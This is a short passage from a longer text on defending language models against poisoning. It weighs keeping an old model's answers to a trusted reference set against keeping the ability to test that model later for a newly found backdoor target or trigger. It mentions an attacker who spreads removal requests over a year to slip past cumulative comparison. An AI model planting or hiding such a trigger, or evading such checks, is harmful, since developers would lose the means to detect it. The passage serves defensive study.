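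That makes it harder to catch an attacker who spreads requests over a year, because the cumulative comparison needs a fixed baseline. As a compromise, the developer could keep only the old model's answers to the trusted reference set. These answers would probably reveal much less about the people who asked for removal, but the developer could no longer test the old model for a target or trigger discovered later.
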